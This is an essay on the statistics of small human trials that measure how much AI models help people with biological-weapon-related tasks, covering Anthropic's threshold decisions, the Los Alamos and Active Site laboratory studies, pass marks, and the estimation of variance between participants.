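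The scale also limits which ratios are possible. Nobody can score more than 100 percent, so with a control mean of 25 percent the ratio can't exceed 4, and Opus 4 would have stayed below the upper line of 5 even if all nine plans had been perfect. Anthropic seems to have anticipated this, because it gives an alternative criterion of "raw uplift ≥ 0.8". If that means a difference of 80 points between the arms, it was also impossible to meet, since the largest possible difference was 75. More likely, it means an average score of 80 percent in the AI arm, a criterion Anthropic had registered in advance for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

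The Opus 4 group fell clearly short of that. The 95 percent interval for its mean runs from about 53 to 73 if ± is an SD, and from 50 to 76 if ± is the interval's half-width. An absolute line like this is much easier to test with nine people because the test doesn't depend on the uncertain control mean. But it doesn't measure uplift, since a group of very strong participants might score 80 without any AI.

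Ratios also depend on the rubric's zero point. If 10 of the control arm's 25 points came from basic steps that everybody gets right, a rubric without those steps would give means of 15 and 53. The ratio for the same plans would then be 3.5, but the difference would still be 38 points.

Something similar may have happened between the two cards. Anthropic originally reported a ratio of about 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but in the Opus 4 card it gives 1.53 under Deloitte's updated rubric. Anthropic doesn't say which participants the new figure covers, so the rubric may not explain the entire change. Still, the ratio for the same model fell by almost 0.6, and Opus 4 was only 0.27 below the threshold.

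The trial of Claude 3.7 Sonnet also allows a rare comparison between two pools of participants, contractors from the company Sepal AI and employees of Anthropic. Both pools had 12 hours over two days.

| Participants | Internet only | With Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% | 2.1 |
| Anthropic staff | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% | 2.1 |

The staff did slightly better in both arms, and one of them scored 91 percent, but the ratios are practically the same. This is only mildly reassuring for anyone worried that the choice of participants decides the result. Anthropic doesn't give the group sizes, but if each group had nine people and the ± values are standard deviations, the two ratios would have had to differ by a factor of about 1.7 to be distinguishable.

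The repetition also makes it reasonable to combine the two ratios, because each pool had its own control arm and the errors in the ratios are therefore independent. Under the same assumptions, the combined interval runs from 1.6 to 2.7, so its upper end is just below the threshold of 2.8. If the ± figures are instead half the width of an interval, the combined interval runs from 1.5 to 3.0, which includes the threshold.

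### Was "unable to rule out" the right conclusion?

Opus 4's point estimate of 2.53 is below the threshold of 2.8, so a reader who looked only at that estimate would have judged the model acceptable. Relying on the point estimate alone is risky with nine people per arm. If a model's true means were 20 without AI and 70 with it, its true ratio would be 3.5, which is above the threshold. But about one trial in seven would give a ratio below 2.8 if the SD were 13, and about one in four would if the SD were 20.

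The safer rule is to require the whole interval to lie below the threshold. But in small trials, many models whose true ratio is below the threshold would fail this test. With a true control mean of 25, a true ratio of 1.5 and an SD of 13, about one trial in three would fail to rule out a ratio of 2.8. Even a model with no effect would fail in about one trial in ten. The developer would then have to apply safeguards that it may not need, or run a larger trial.

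Anthropic applied a higher standard to Opus 4 than it was sure the model needed. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company's policy allows this, and that it may remove the protections if further testing shows the model to be below the threshold. The decision also rested on evidence from outside the trial. Deloitte's specialists questioned the models over three days and found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process with Opus 4, and the model had improved on several automated tests. Other evidence suggested lower risk, such as the critical failures in every participant's plan.

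The conclusion about Sonnet 4 is more open to doubt, because Anthropic claimed to have ruled something out. The model's ratio was 1.70, with a Fieller interval of 1.2 to 2.7 if ± is the SD, or 1.0 to 3.6 if it is half the width of a confidence interval. So whether the trial excluded 2.8 depends on the meaning of ±, which Anthropic didn't define. The company had other grounds here too, since Deloitte found Sonnet 4 similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly below Opus 4. Anthropic called the uplift results initial and planned more testing, which it did not expect to change the outcome.

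Anthropic also didn't say in advance how close a result could come to a line and still count as below it. With the line at 2.8, it had treated 2.1 as below and later treated 2.53 as too close to rule out. A rule based on the interval would have shown where between those two values the real boundary lay.

### A ratio of 1.97 against a line of 2

Anthropic's card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, describes a different trial meant to test for ASL-4, a higher danger level. PhD-level experts wrote a detailed laboratory protocol, and the rubric included 18 possible critical failures, any of which would probably ruin the procedure. Anthropic registered in advance that either an uplift ratio above 2 or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures in the AI arm would be an important sign of increasing capability.

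The result was a ratio of 1.97 and an average of 5.8 failures. Anthropic described the model as below the threshold.

The trial had no realistic chance of distinguishing a ratio of 1.97 from 2. The AI arm had ten people and the control arm had eleven. The AI arm averaged 66.8 percent, so a ratio of 1.97 implies a control mean of about 33.9 percent. If one control participant had scored six points lower, the ratio would have exceeded 2. Anthropic's text gives no measure of spread for this trial, but the planning trial's individual scores had an SD of 13 to 20 points. If the same was true here, the interval for the ratio would be between 1.5 to 2.6 (for an SD of 13) and 1.3 to 3.0 (for an SD of 20).

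This result was closer to its threshold than the Opus 4 result was, but Anthropic interpreted it less cautiously. It called the criteria highly conservative, questioned whether written protocols predict success in practice, and cited testing by outside experts. It also asked more virologists for feedback on the trial. These are sensible reasons not to rely on the ratio, but they would apply equally if the ratio had been 2.03.

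The same card shows how a change in the control arm affects comparisons between models. In an earlier round, participants with Opus 4 averaged 49.8 percent, which was 1.82 times the control mean. Participants with Opus 4.5 averaged 17 points more, but the ratio rose only to 1.97 because the control arm also improved. People in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days instead of two, so Anthropic was right to divide each model's average by the control mean from its own trial. Dividing the Opus 4.5 average by the older control mean would have given a ratio of about 2.4 and attributed the effect of the two extra days to the AI.

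### Counting critical failures

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, repeats the protocol trial with a newer model. The participants were biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or defence. The groups were of very different sizes:

| Group | Size | Average critical failures, out of 18 | Days available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 6 | shown only in a chart | not stated |
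| With Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 | 3 |
| With Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 | |
| With Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 | 4 |

Everyone had 16 hours of working time, whatever the number of days. (The figure of 5.6 for Opus 4.5 differs from the 5.8 in that model's own card, and Anthropic doesn't explain the change.) An average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures in the Mythos Preview group would have been notable.

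The comparison with this threshold is the most secure in the trial. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, so every participant had more failures than the threshold. All but two participants had at least four. Since the mean was 4.3, the SD in that group can be at most about 2, and the 95 percent interval for the mean can be no wider than about 2.9 to 5.7. That is far enough from the threshold for a sample of twelve people to be enough.

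Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 would have met the older criterion, used for Opus 4.5, which treated an average below 4.5 as an important sign. But the margin was much smaller than the trial could measure. Anthropic had warned that it might revise the criteria. By April 2026, it had also rewritten its policy and was using the trial as evidence about known weapons instead of the higher danger level. It justified the stricter bar by noting that the protocol was already published. That may be reasonable, but a fixed threshold prevents wishful reading only if it isn't moved when results get close to it.

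Anthropic reports that the protocols written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than those of the control group. The control arm was the smallest, with six people, so the standard error of its mean is about 40 percent larger than it would be with twelve. A significant difference with so few people suggests a large effect, but the estimate may exaggerate it, as any significant result from a small trial may.

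Anthropic claims only that Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 "on average", and that caution is justified. The difference between the group averages is 2.3 critical failures. The best Opus 4.6 protocol also had two critical failures, but its group averaged 6.6, so results in that group must have varied more. If the standard deviation there was about 3, the difference is roughly 2.2 standard errors from zero, which is borderline significant.

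People with Mythos Preview averaged only 1.3 fewer critical failures than people with Opus 4.5, and the two groups were in different trials with different deadlines. Such a comparison is weak evidence. For example, people with Opus 4.6 averaged one more critical failure than people with its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 may have been less helpful for this task, but the shorter deadline or chance in recruiting ten people could also explain a difference of that size. If so, they could also explain most of Mythos Preview's advantage.

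The five runs in which the model worked alone vary because one system produces different outputs on different attempts, which corresponds to within-person variance. They contain no between-person variance, so they should not be read as a fifth group of people. For the same reason, five runs can estimate the model's average more precisely than five participants could estimate a population's.

In another trial in the same card, ten PhD-level biologists with access to Mythos Preview developed catastrophic scenarios. Anthropic's criterion was whether at least one participant produced a plan that graders considered both credible and substantially improved by the model, and nobody did. Anthropic describes no control arm, and without one the graders had to judge the uplift from the plans themselves.

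### Later decisions and outside criticism

The planning trial addressed a threshold for helping people with basic technical training produce a known weapon. That threshold is no longer a close call, because in September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help such people do this. The open question is now whether models cross the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Mythos 5 did not, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion for Claude Opus 5 in July, and again expressed some uncertainty for Mythos 5.1. As models get closer to a threshold, a trial needs more people to determine which side they are on.

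Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that most public multiple-choice benchmarks on biological risk had rapidly saturated, meaning that models score near the maximum. A saturated test can't show that a model is below a safety threshold, so assessments rely more on human trials and expert judgment.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agreed with the decision to release that model under ASL-3, but argued that Anthropic's process for making such decisions was breaking down and would not reliably give the right answer for Opus 5. He was criticizing the process as a whole, not the statistics of the trials.

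*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines an automated design task in which Anthropic compares the model with earlier human participants. It estimates that the humans had 2 to 10 times as many resources as the model. If so, the comparison understates what the model can do. The review also criticises Anthropic for developing no new automated tests for novel weapons since at least late May 2026.

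Anthropic acknowledges in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that written trials are imperfect proxies, and presents them as evidence that uplift is plausible. About ten people per arm can support that claim. The company had also run a laboratory pilot with eight people and was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study, partly because a bigger sample would measure uplift more clearly.

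## What happens when few participants, or nearly all, succeed?

The larger laboratory study that Anthropic co-sponsored had 153 participants, but only nine completed its main task, four with AI and five without. Its main outcome was whether each participant completed that task. With so few completions, its uplift ratio is less certain than the one from Anthropic's planning trial, which had only about nine people per arm but gave each of them a graded score.

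### What a pass mark throws away

Researchers can turn any score into a yes-or-no outcome by setting a pass mark. The table shows this for the invented trial with ten people per arm, where the mean score was 40 without AI and 52 with it. Every row uses the same scores.

| Pass mark | Passes, internet alone | Passes, with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 3 | 6 | 2.0 |
| 70 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
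| 80 | 0 | 1 | none |
| 95 | 0 | 0 | none |

With a pass mark of 95, nobody passes and the trial shows no effect, which is called a floor effect. With a pass mark of 15, nearly everyone passes, which is a ceiling effect. Nine of the ten control participants pass, so the ratio couldn't exceed about 1.1 however good the AI was. With a pass mark of 70, the ratio of 2 depends on the one control participant who scored 77. If she had scored 69, no control participant would have passed and the ratio would be undefined. If a second control participant had passed, the ratio would be 1.

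A pass mark registers the AI's help only to people near it. Someone who improves from 20 to 35 fails a test with a pass mark of 70 either way, and someone who improves from 80 to 90 passes either way. If scores follow a bell curve, the share of people near the pass mark is proportional to φ, the height of the standard curve at that point. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with a pass rate of p is p(1 − p). For a small effect, a trial that records only passes therefore needs about p(1 − p)/φ² times as many people as a trial that analyses the scores:

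| Share of people who pass | People needed, compared with using scores |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 times |
| 20% or 80% | 2.0 times |
| 10% or 90% | 2.9 times |
| 5% or 95% | 4.5 times |
| 1% or 99% | 14 times |

When few people succeed without AI, a small trial can still detect a large effect, because the success rate has room to rise. Fisher's exact test, a common choice for small counts, gives the probability that chance alone would divide the successes between the arms at least this unevenly. With ten people per arm and no successes in the control arm, at least five AI users must succeed for the result to be significant. If all ten AI users succeed, the result is significant only if at most five control participants do. In a trial of this size, the effect of an AI system that made everyone succeed would usually go undetected if 80 percent of people could succeed without it.

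### When nobody succeeds

If the true success rate is p, the probability that none of n people succeeds is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 percent, which is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| People, none successful | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |

For larger groups, the bound is close to 3/n. The same formula works in reverse when everyone succeeds, so ten successes out of ten show only that the true rate is probably above 74 percent.

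In Anthropic's scenario trial with Claude Mythos Preview, none of ten biologists produced a plan that met the company's criterion. That result is compatible with a quarter of all such biologists being able to produce one. To put the upper bound on that share below 1 percent, the company would have needed about 300 participants with no successes. If neither arm of a trial has any successes, the trial provides no information about the ratio of their success rates.

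### Two pilots in which people managed without AI

Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot had eight participants and used basic procedures. Some participants had a version of Claude and the others had only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well on all the tasks, including the people without AI. It concluded that the pilot was not strong evidence either way. When the control group scores near the maximum, even a useful AI has little room to improve the results.

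The company also took the pilot as a sign that tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people normally learn at the bench, may be less of an obstacle than many had suggested. A ceiling effect isn't a problem for this claim, which is about how well people do without AI, but the small sample weakens it. If four people had only the internet and all four passed a task, the true pass rate could still be as low as 47 percent.

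Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States ran a similar pilot, published in December 2025 as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Ten employees who had never worked in a laboratory each had up to two attempts at a routine three-day procedure. Five had only the internet, and five also had ChatGPT o1. A separate laboratory test checked the final product.

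| What counts as success | Internet alone (5 people) | With AI (5 people) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three days at the first attempt | 1 | 3 | 3.0 |
| All three days within two attempts | 3 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Final product confirmed | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |

Each row describes the same ten people, and the ratio ranges from 1.3 to 3. None of these differences is close to significant, and even 1 against 3 has a p-value of 0.52. An expert also helped participants who got stuck, which made success more likely in both groups and makes it hard to interpret the counts as unaided performance.

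The Los Alamos researchers considered their task too easy. They wanted a task with high "resolution", meaning that few or no people could complete it without AI. With five people per arm and no successes in the control arm, four of the five AI users would have to succeed for a significant result. But they argued that formal significance tests make little sense for uplift studies because people's aptitude and motivation vary too much. They recommended recording in detail the mistakes people make at each stage and how they use the AI.

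They did offer a rule of thumb for sample size, which is that the AI group should have about as many people as the inverse of the probability that a real attacker would give up after a failed attempt. If that probability is 1 percent, the group should have at least 100 people, which they justified by wanting to detect success that occurs about 1 percent of the time. The rule is hard to defend, because the probability that an attacker gives up is different from the probability that he succeeds. Even if the success rate were 1 percent, a group of 100 would have a 37 percent chance of no successes. Their advice on careful description is more useful. In the Los Alamos pilot, such description revealed that an earlier version of ChatGPT told people to press red buttons on equipment that had none.

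### A large trial with nine successes

A harder task avoids the ceiling, but it may be too hard for the AI users as well. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which this happened. The non-profit Active Site ran the trial between June and August 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

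The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to the internet alone and 77 to the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. Participants then worked alone, without instructions, on five tasks that used harmless materials and together represented the steps of producing a virus. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which arm each sample came from.

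The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. In the AI arm, 4 of 77 participants (5.2 percent) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet arm. The table also shows the results for each task. The counts follow from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published. The p-values are for a one-sided test of whether AI helps.

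| Outcome | Internet alone (76) | With AI (77) | Ratio (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (preliminary task) | 59 | 63 | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 42 | 53 | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.06 |
| Molecular cloning | 14 | 12 | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 9 | 14 | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.19 |
| RNA quantification | 5 | 8 | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.29 |
| All three core tasks | 5 | 4 | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.76 |

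The intervals widen as successes become rarer, although the number of people stays the same. With a successes among n people in one arm and b among m in the other, the SE of the log ratio is approximately

√(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/m)

For the core tasks this gives 0.65. If 1,530 people had taken part and only the same nine had succeeded, it would be 0.67. When success is rare, the precision of the ratio depends almost entirely on the number of successes. If two more AI users and two fewer control participants had succeeded, the ratio would have been almost 2 instead of 0.79.

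The pipetting result has a narrow interval partly because 59 of the 76 participants in the control arm succeeded, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.29. Counting failures instead gives 17 without AI and 14 with it, a ratio of 0.81 with an interval from about 0.4 to 1.5. So the AI may have cut failures by more than half or increased them by half.

Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes. Based on pilot simulations, they expected 18.8 percent of the internet arm and 40.4 percent of the AI arm to complete the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per arm would have given the trial 90 percent power. Experts and skilled forecasters in a companion study were less optimistic but still expected 12 and 27 percent, respectively.

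The researchers later recalculated the trial's power using the success rate observed in the internet arm. The power was about 36 percent for an odds ratio of 2 and 73 percent for an odds ratio of 3. Odds are the number of successes per failure, so when success is this rare, an odds ratio of 2 means nearly twice as many successes. The trial would have missed an effect of that size nearly two times out of three. With five successes in the internet arm, the AI arm would have needed about 13 for a significant result.

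But the trial is much more informative about the absolute difference than about the ratio. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points, which clearly excludes both the 21.6 points the researchers had planned for and the 15 points the forecasters expected. The success rate in the AI arm was probably no higher than about 13 percent.

### The cell-culture result

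Cell culture was the only task in the main part of the trial with success rates near the middle, and it came closest to showing an effect. In the full analysis set, which includes every randomised participant, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it (p = 0.059). One more success in the AI arm would have lowered the p-value to about 0.04.

Hong and colleagues also analysed the per-protocol set, the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. In this set, 51 of the 64 participants with AI succeeded (79.7 percent), compared with 40 of the 64 without it (62.5 percent; p = 0.025).

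The full set is the better basis for a conclusion, because random assignment makes the two arms comparable only when nobody is left out. Similar numbers fell below the attendance limit in each arm, 13 with AI and 12 without, but they may have been different kinds of people. For example, if frustration with the AI led weak participants to stop coming, those who remained in the AI arm would be stronger than those who remained in the other. The per-protocol result also depends on the one-sided test, since a two-sided test would double the p-value to about 0.05. The researchers also tested four secondary outcomes without correcting for their number, reasoning that each measured a different skill. If the AI had no effect and the four tests were independent, there would be an almost 19 percent chance of at least one significant result.

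### Measuring partial progress

Time to success is a finer measure than success alone, because a yes-or-no outcome treats someone who succeeds in week three the same as someone who succeeds in week eight. People with AI completed the cell-culture task about six days earlier on average than people without it, a significant difference. For anyone who never succeeded, this average counts the time up to the end of the trial. People with AI also needed fewer attempts.

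Hong and colleagues also preregistered a milestone for each task that was easier to reach than full success. A larger share of participants reached it with AI than without in cell culture (75 against 65 percent), cloning (29 against 24 percent) and RNA quantification (18 against 9 percent), but none of these differences was significant. In virus production, both rates were 13 percent. Most of the milestones came late in the procedure, so they were subject to the same floor effect as the final outcomes.

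The most detailed analysis divided the four main tasks into 22 steps. The AI arm had a higher completion rate than the other arm at every step except the last step of molecular cloning. These 21 leads are weaker evidence than they would be if the steps were independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, and the same people appear in all four tasks, so an arm with slightly more capable participants would lead at most steps even if the AI had no effect.

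A better analysis uses the furthest step each person reached in each task. Hong and colleagues fitted an ordinal regression, a model for outcomes that have an order but no fixed distances between them. For each task, it estimates a single odds ratio for getting further with AI. The probability that this ratio is above 1 ranged from 81 to 96 percent across tasks. The result for each task therefore suggests a benefit, but the usual 95 percent interval always includes 1, which would mean that AI had no effect.

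The model assumes that the AI multiplies the odds of getting past every step by the same factor, but the cloning results give reason to doubt this. People with AI asked for their first materials sooner than the control group, but they asked for the correct materials at about the same rate, and slightly fewer of them finished. How much AI helps people get started may therefore be a poor guide to how much it helps them finish.

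The definition of a step can also be wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks of the AI arm in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and RAND. The trial had recorded 56 people as having requested the correct materials for cloning, but many of them had also requested incorrect ones. Only 29 people used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. A graded outcome has more statistical power than a pass-or-fail one, but this is of little use if the grades don't measure progress.

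The Los Alamos researchers suggest a different remedy, dividing a procedure into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. An early mistake then doesn't prevent researchers from measuring performance on later segments. Active Site's trial partly did this, but participants had to keep cells alive in the cell-culture task before they could attempt virus production.

### Pooling the tasks

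Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one analysis, which gave them 765 yes-or-no results instead of 153. Because each participant contributed five results, they used a mixed model with a term for each person's skill. They also let the effect of AI differ between tasks.

Including a term for participant skill considerably improved the model's predictions of results left out of the fitting. On a logarithmic scale where higher is better, the model scored −309 with the term and −363 without it. The gap was smaller among participants with good attendance, but still large.

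The raw counts show the same thing. Among the people who attended regularly, 26 succeeded at cloning and 22 at virus production. If success at the two tasks had been unrelated, four or five people would have managed both. But nine completed both, and cell culture as well. A few capable or determined participants account for much of the primary outcome, and chance determined how many of them were in each arm.

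For a new task of the same kind, the model estimates an uplift ratio of 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and an 85.5 percent probability that AI helps at all. The raw ratio for the core tasks was 0.79, but the model estimates 1.32 because it also uses data from the tasks in which more people succeeded.

This estimate uses more of the data than the primary outcome does, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people finished. Changing the outcome at that point can move the estimate from 0.79 to 1.25 or 1.42, and the interval around 1.42 does not account for that choice. Hong and colleagues reduced this problem by labelling the analysis as post hoc, publishing their code, and choosing between models by predictive accuracy, not effect size. The alternative models gave similar pooled results, but the estimate is still best treated as a prediction to test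 in the next trial.

A change of plan does much less harm if the researchers make it before they know who was in which arm. Hong and colleagues replaced their original significance test at that stage because that test doesn't work well with so few successes. They also lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original value, to match what their own staff could achieve under trial conditions.

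### Who succeeded

The researchers looked for traits that predicted success, but only in cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the other tasks. In the internet arm, each additional standard deviation on a test of nonverbal reasoning was associated with nearly twice the odds of success (odds ratio 1.95, interval 1.11 to 3.44). In the AI arm, the odds ratio was 1.84 and not quite statistically significant.

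The odds ratios for reasoning ability with and without AI are almost the same, and a direct test of the difference gave a p-value of 0.90, so these results don't support the conclusion that reasoning ability mattered only without AI. Only 127 people took the reasoning test, which came at the end of the study, so it provides little information about those who left early.

Participants' AI use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), but neither the amount of use nor the number of images they uploaded predicted success. The AI may still have helped. Participants chose how much to use it, and those who were stuck may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit.

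None of the traits that Hong and colleagues examined, including experience with biology and with AI, significantly changed the effect of AI. A trial that can barely detect the average effect is unlikely to detect differences in that effect between participants.

### Is the null result reassuring?

Some people took the result as good news. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, discussed it in a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. He wrote that it surprised most experts and forecasters, and that several lowered their risk estimates somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together once respondents had seen the result and each other's forecasts. The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* presented the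 trial as a sign that models still fall short as laboratory assistants, and quoted Joe Torres, another senior author of the trial, as saying that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

This reading is right about the absolute difference. In the summer of 2025, AI did not enable a large share of novices to complete the core tasks. The forecasters had associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the probability of a human-caused outbreak, and the trial's results rule out a ratio of 5.

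The result doesn't exclude a ratio of 2, however. An increase of seven percentage points, at the edge of the interval, would roughly double the number of people who succeed, because the starting rate is 6.6 percent. If many people tried to make a weapon, the same ratio would double the number who succeeded. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the results as not significant but suggestive of a positive trend.

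Righetti warned that such trials may underestimate what AI can do outside them. They measure the model together with people's ability to use it, and 40 percent of the AI arm never uploaded an image. Someone with a strong motive and months to practise might do better. But the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and it did not require anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous procedure. METR reports Righetti's view that nobody yet knows whether the trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

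Why participants failed also matters. If they lacked manual skill, better models might not help much, but if the AI misled them, better models would. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the AI often misled participants in the cloning task. Twelve people in the AI arm completed it, which is 21 percent of the 56 who appeared to have chosen the right materials, but 41 percent of the 29 who had actually used a workable approach. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and they expect that a new trial could show more uplift.

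The 41 percent figure is probably too optimistic for novices in general. The 29 were not a random sample, and people who recognised the right approach despite bad advice were probably better at the laboratory work too. Correct advice for everyone would bring weaker participants to that stage, and a smaller share of them would succeed. But the total could still rise well above twelve with a success rate below 41 percent.

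Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity specialists rely too much on lack of laboratory experience as a protection, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. The control arm's results give this some support. Using only the internet, 55 percent of the novices completed the cell-culture task, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But only 18 percent of the same group completed the cloning task and 12 percent the virus production task, so inexperience was still a considerable obstacle for most of them.

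## How is the variation between participants estimated?

The calculations so far used assumed values for the SD and for ρ, the share of variance that lies between people. In a real trial, researchers have to estimate both, usually from the same few participants whose differences cause the problem.

### The standard deviation of ten scores

To estimate the SD in an arm, researchers square each person's distance from the arm's mean, add up the squares, divide by n − 1 and take the square root. They divide by n − 1 instead of n because the arm's mean is calculated from the same scores and so lies closer to them than the true mean does. For the ten control participants in the invented trial, the squares add up to 3,564, so the variance is 3,564/9 = 396 and the SD is 19.9.

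This estimate is itself uncertain. If scores follow a bell curve, the 95 percent interval for the true SD depends only on the estimate and the number of people:

| People | True SD as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.46 |
| 50 | 0.84 to 1.25 |
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.16 |

The control arm's estimate of 19.9 is therefore compatible with a true SD from 13.7 to 36.3. With five participants, as in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, the interval's upper end is almost five times its lower end.

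The confidence interval for the AI's effect already allows for uncertainty in the SD. With two arms of ten, it extends 2.10 standard errors in each direction, instead of the 1.96 used if the SD were known. But the uncertainty matters a great deal when researchers use a pilot to plan a larger trial. To detect an effect of 12 points with 80 percent power, they need about 22 people per arm if the true SD is 13.7, but about 145 if it is 36.3.

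Pooling the two arms helps a little. It gives an SD of 20.9 with an interval from 15.8 to 30.9, but it assumes that the AI doesn't change how much people differ.

The intervals are too narrow if a few people have extreme results. Work times, for example, are often skewed, with logarithms that follow a bell curve. If the SD of such times is half the mean, which is typical of Prechelt's programming experiments, the variance estimated from ten people is about 1.8 times as uncertain as the formula for normally distributed data implies. Estimating the SD of the log times avoids this problem.

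### Separating people from tasks

To separate lasting differences between people from luck, researchers need several scores from each person. Here are invented scores for five people from the same arm, who all did the same three tasks:

| Person | Task A | Task B | Task C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 27 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 50 | 20 | 26 | 32 |
| 3 | 55 | 42 | 23 | 40 |
| 4 | 45 | 42 | 51 | 46 |
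| 5 | 75 | 59 | 52 | 62 |
| Mean | 50 | 38 | 32 | 40 |

The first step is to estimate the error variance. Person 1 averages 20 points below the overall mean of 40, and task A is 10 points easier than average, so without any luck she would score 40 − 20 + 10 = 30 on it. She scored 25, so the error is −5. The squares of all 15 errors add up to 720. Dividing this by (5 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 8, for the same reason that a sample variance is divided by n − 1, gives an error variance of 90.

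The variance of the five people's means is 246. Some of that is luck, because each mean still contains a third of the error variance:

between-person variance = 246 − 90/3 = 216

The same method gives the variance in task difficulty. The task means have a variance of 84, and each is an average over five people, so the estimate is 84 − 90/5 = 66.

The value of ρ from these numbers depends on how tasks are assigned. If everyone does the same tasks, difficulty doesn't affect how people compare with each other, and ρ is 216/(216 + 90), or 0.71. If each person gets a different task at random, difficulty adds to the luck in each person's result, and ρ is 216/(216 + 66 + 90), or 0.58. A published ρ is useful for planning only if it's clear from the report which calculation was used.

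With so few people, the estimate of ρ is very uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the estimate of 0.71 runs from 0.17 to 0.96. Even with ten people and eight tasks, an estimate of 0.5 has an interval from about 0.26 to 0.79.

The error in this calculation also includes any special match between a person and a task. If person 4 did well on task C because she used to do similar work, she would probably do well on it again, so that part of the error isn't luck. Researchers can separate it from luck only if people attempt the same task, or a very similar one, a second time. In a trial with two arms, researchers also have to calculate the variances within each arm, or they would count the effect of the AI as a difference between people.

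One yes-or-no result per person isn't enough to estimate the variation between participants. Suppose that 30 percent of people succeed at a task. This could be because everyone has a 30 percent chance of success, in which case people don't differ and ρ is 0, or because 30 percent of people always succeed and the rest never do, in which case ρ is 1. The number of successes in a random sample of ten people has the same distribution either way, so no analysis can tell the two cases apart.

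Giving each person a second, equally difficult task would show whether everyone has a 30 percent chance of success or 30 percent of people always succeed and the rest always fail. In the first case, 9 percent of people would succeed at both tasks, and in the second, 30 percent would. In general, the share who succeed at both equals the square of the success rate plus the variance of people's chances of success. Hong and colleagues could include a term for each participant's skill only because each participant had five yes-or-no results.

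### People and tasks as samples

Real trials are messier than the table. People skip tasks, the arms differ in size, and each arm has its own mean. A mixed model handles all of this at once. For person i on task j, with A = 1 if the person had the AI and A = 0 if not, it is the familiar sum of the parts of a score with one new term, sⱼ:

score = μ + βA + pᵢ + rᵢA + tⱼ + sⱼA + error

Here μ is the average without AI, β the average effect of the AI, pᵢ the effect of the person, rᵢ the person's own response to AI and tⱼ the effect of the task. The new term is how much more or less than average the AI helps with this task. The model estimates μ and β as single numbers, but for the other terms it mainly estimates their variances.

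Statisticians call a term such as pᵢ random if they treat the people in the trial as a sample from a larger population, and fixed if they are interested only in those people. The blog post *stimuli as fixed effect fallacy* (2012) explains that standard analyses in psychology treat participants as random but the words, pictures or questions they respond to as fixed.

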